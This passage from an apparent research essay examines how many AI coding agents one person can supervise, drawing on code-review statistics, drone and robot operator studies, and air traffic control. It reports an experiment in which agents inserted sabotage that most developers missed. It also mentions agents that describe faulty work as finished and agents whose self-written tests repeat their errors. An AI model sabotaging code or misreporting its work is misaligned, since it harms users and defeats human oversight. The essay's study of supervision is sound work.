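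Developers' output rose as they gained experience with the AI tools. They produced about 1.5 times as many pull requests after three months of use as before they started, and about twice as many after nine. He et al. caution that people who produce more also use the tools more, and that newer models were released during the same months. Among engineers, the gain did not differ significantly by seniority.

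The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Because the total tripled while the reviewed share fell, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose to roughly nine times its earlier level.

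The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. So the developers' greater experience with AI did not visibly increase how much careful reviewing each person did. They may still have chosen well which changes to read closely, as a controller chooses which aircraft to focus on. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise, which fits that explanation. But automated reviewers, which covered 84 percent of pull requests by the end, may have caught the problems instead. He and colleagues also warn that such measures can miss defects, and they could not see how carefully developers had checked their agents' work before submitting it.

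Public code shows a similar trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured how often someone other than the author formally reviewed changes to open-source AI research software. For the group it calls "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent. The gap in review rates between AI-written and other changes disappeared when the analysis weighted contributors, so a few very productive people may account for much of the gap.

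Some developers see no need to reverse this trend. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a dispute between people who see human review as the bottleneck and people who think humans must remain accountable at every step. One company, StrongDM, tells its agents that humans must not review their code. That would remove one limit on how many agents a person can supervise, but only because nobody would be supervising the code.

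### What operators of drones and robots learned

Long before coding agents existed, researchers were studying how many machines one person can supervise. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) summarizes early simulations in which one operator controlled 1 to 12 uncrewed aircraft, or 1 to 8 ground vehicles, under various levels of automation. An operator who flies each aircraft by hand will manage fewer than one who only sets goals, so the highest numbers depend as much on the machines as on the people.

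Other older studies suggest that practice and background help. In *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (Chiou, Talha and Stolkin, 2019), operators of one remote robot improved with practice at both steering it and a distracting second task. The improvement on the second task suggests that practice freed some attention, which operators would need to supervise more robots. In *Video Game Experience And Gender As Predictors Of Performance And Stress*, 101 people each supervised several simulated drones for an hour. Those with more gaming expertise did better on a demanding surveillance task but also trusted the automation more, so people with the skill to supervise more agents may also be more willing to let them run without intervening.

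The largest number comes from a 2023 field study by Adams and colleagues. *GURU* (2026) reports that one person in the study supervised 100 robots of different kinds, but that the measured workload repeatedly crossed a threshold for overload. The person could run the fleet but had little spare capacity to handle problems.

The newer experiments measure how well people supervise a fixed number of robots. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to watch one simulated robot explore tunnels and to step in once per run if it got into difficulty. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than people with more experience. The robot explored no more ground with a novice's help than it did alone, but it explored more with help from intermediate and experienced operators.

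Expert controllers, by contrast, tend to act early, but experts in both jobs seem to base their timing on how much harm a delay could do. A stuck robot usually loses only time while the operator waits, and it may free itself. Two converging jets can't stop, so waiting leaves the controller fewer options. Supervisors of coding agents would need to let an agent keep working on a failing test but step in quickly to stop it from deleting customer data.

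The novices also rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as the experts' 6.8, while the intermediates rated theirs at 4.2. An employer therefore couldn't rely on people's own judgment of how many agents they can handle. These findings are tentative, because only five people counted as experienced and only 19 of the 27 gave confidence ratings. The analysis also seems to treat each person's four runs as independent, which would make the differences in timing look more certain than they are.

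*A Multi-Operator Mixed-Reality Interface for Multi-Robot Control and Coordination* (2026) tested 18 pairs of people who shared three robots and used headsets to search for targets. Participants who had controlled robots remotely before found an average of 4.87 targets over two ten-minute trials, and the others found 2.69. Pairs with more experience of supervising several robots also tended to do better. Pairs improved with practice, from 3.28 targets in their first trial to 4.89 in their second. But every pair had three robots, so the experiment can't show whether experience would have let them supervise more.

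### How an agent differs from an aircraft

An aircraft is easier to predict than an AI agent. It follows a filed route, and at 450 knots it travels about 3.75 nautical miles in 30 seconds, so a controller who looks away for that long knows roughly where to find it. In the same time, an agent can rewrite one line or change forty files, and it may be hard to predict which from its assigned task.

Separation is also a measurable rule that a controller can check on the display. A developer has no such measure for whether a tax change is correct. The code may run without errors and still charge the wrong amount in one country, and the agent will describe it as finished. If a controller wrongly dismisses an aircraft, any conflict that follows will usually show on the display within minutes, but a developer may not learn of a mistake until a customer complains months later.

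People are poor at finding faults hidden in work that looks complete. Long and colleagues cite an experiment in which more than 100 developers worked with coding agents, and 94 percent failed to detect sabotage the agent inserted. Even when a monitor warned them, 56 percent accepted malicious code. Sabotage is harder to spot than most ordinary mistakes, but the developers missed it mainly because they did little review.

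Agents are in some ways easier to supervise than aircraft. A developer can pause an agent, have two agents try the same task, or undo a change, none of which a controller can do with an aircraft. In a sample of nearly a million agent actions, most of them outside Claude Code, Anthropic judged that only 0.8 percent seemed irreversible. A supervisor who sorted actions by consequence would therefore have few to check carefully beforehand, provided they could recognize those few.

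### Can supervisors develop reliable intuition?

Expert controllers can sort traffic quickly because they have learned which patterns lead to trouble. Whether supervisors of AI agents can do the same depends on what they can learn from their work. Klein had studied the successes of experienced firefighters and Kahneman had shown how intuition goes wrong, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed that a quick judgment can be trusted only if the environment has regular patterns and the person has had a good opportunity to learn them. Larrick and Feiler add in *Expertise in Decision Making* that the feedback has to be immediate and accurate.

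Supervisors get plenty of practice, since Claude Code's users average 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic, or about 1,000 hours in a working year. But the patterns in agents' behavior may not last long enough to learn. The company that He and colleagues studied went through three major model releases between September 2025 and February 2026. At that rate, nine or ten new models would appear in the two years that the fastest American controllers need to qualify. A supervisor who has learned that an agent mishandles dates may keep checking them after a new model gets them right, and miss a fault that the old model didn't have.

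Feedback is also a problem because a developer's hasty approvals, like a trainee controller's wrong dismissals, will mostly seem correct at the time, so both people will gain confidence faster than skill.

People can make AI agents' work more regular. An automated test produces a clear result within minutes, and the same criteria apply whichever model wrote the code. Supervisors can use logs to trace a fault that appears late back to the decision that caused it. A standard task format could work like an aircraft's filed route, stating which files an agent may change, what it may not touch and how to tell when the work is done. An agent that edited a file outside its list would then stand out, much like an aircraft leaving its assigned altitude.

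These aids give regular cues only for what somebody thought to specify. Tests won't catch the missing sold-out filter unless someone wrote one for it, and an agent that writes its own tests can repeat its misunderstanding in them. Software is also an unusually favorable case because running code can show whether it works, which a lawyer can't do with a contract. Anthropic points out that in some fields, checking an agent's work takes the same expertise as doing it.

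Much of what a supervisor has to learn doesn't depend on the model. Deleting customer data is dangerous whichever agent proposes it, and the tax code, its tests and the invoices will still belong together after the next model release. Judging consequences and grouping tasks require knowledge of the shop, which changes slowly. But to know when to believe an agent that says it has finished, a supervisor has to know that agent, and this knowledge may be out of date within months. Training should therefore help more with judging consequences and grouping tasks than with knowing when to believe an agent.

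### A test of controllers' methods

No published study seems to have taught controllers' methods to people who supervise AI agents and then measured how many agents they could handle. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) is fairly close in subject. It applies a general framework for human oversight to air traffic control, but it uses controllers' work as an example and doesn't test their methods on anyone else.

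An experiment could test whether training helps by randomly assigning developers to two groups. One would spend perhaps ten hours learning to sort tasks by consequence, group related ones, choose actions that need little follow-up and refuse work. The other would spend the same ten hours supervising agents without instruction. Without this second group, any benefit might come from practice alone, which improved the robot operators' results after a single trial. Both groups would use the same tools and model version.

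Each person would then supervise two, four, six, eight and ten agents in turn. The researchers would plant serious faults in some of the work, including work that an agent reports as finished, and add harmless oddities to measure false alarms. A person's capacity would be the largest number of agents they could supervise while still catching, say, 90 percent of the serious faults and not leaving other agents waiting too long. Measuring capacity by completed tasks would reward people for approving everything.

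The experiment would have to be larger than most of those described here. To distinguish a group that catches 90 percent of the faults from one that catches 80 percent, researchers would need about 200 planted faults per group at each fleet size, or 40 people who each face five. They would actually need more than that, because one person's results on different faults are not independent.

The developers should return a few months later to supervise a new model on a new project. If the trained group keeps its advantage, the methods transfer to a different agent and different work. If the advantage disappears, repeating the test with only the model or only the project changed would show whether the training relied on knowledge of the original model or of the original project.
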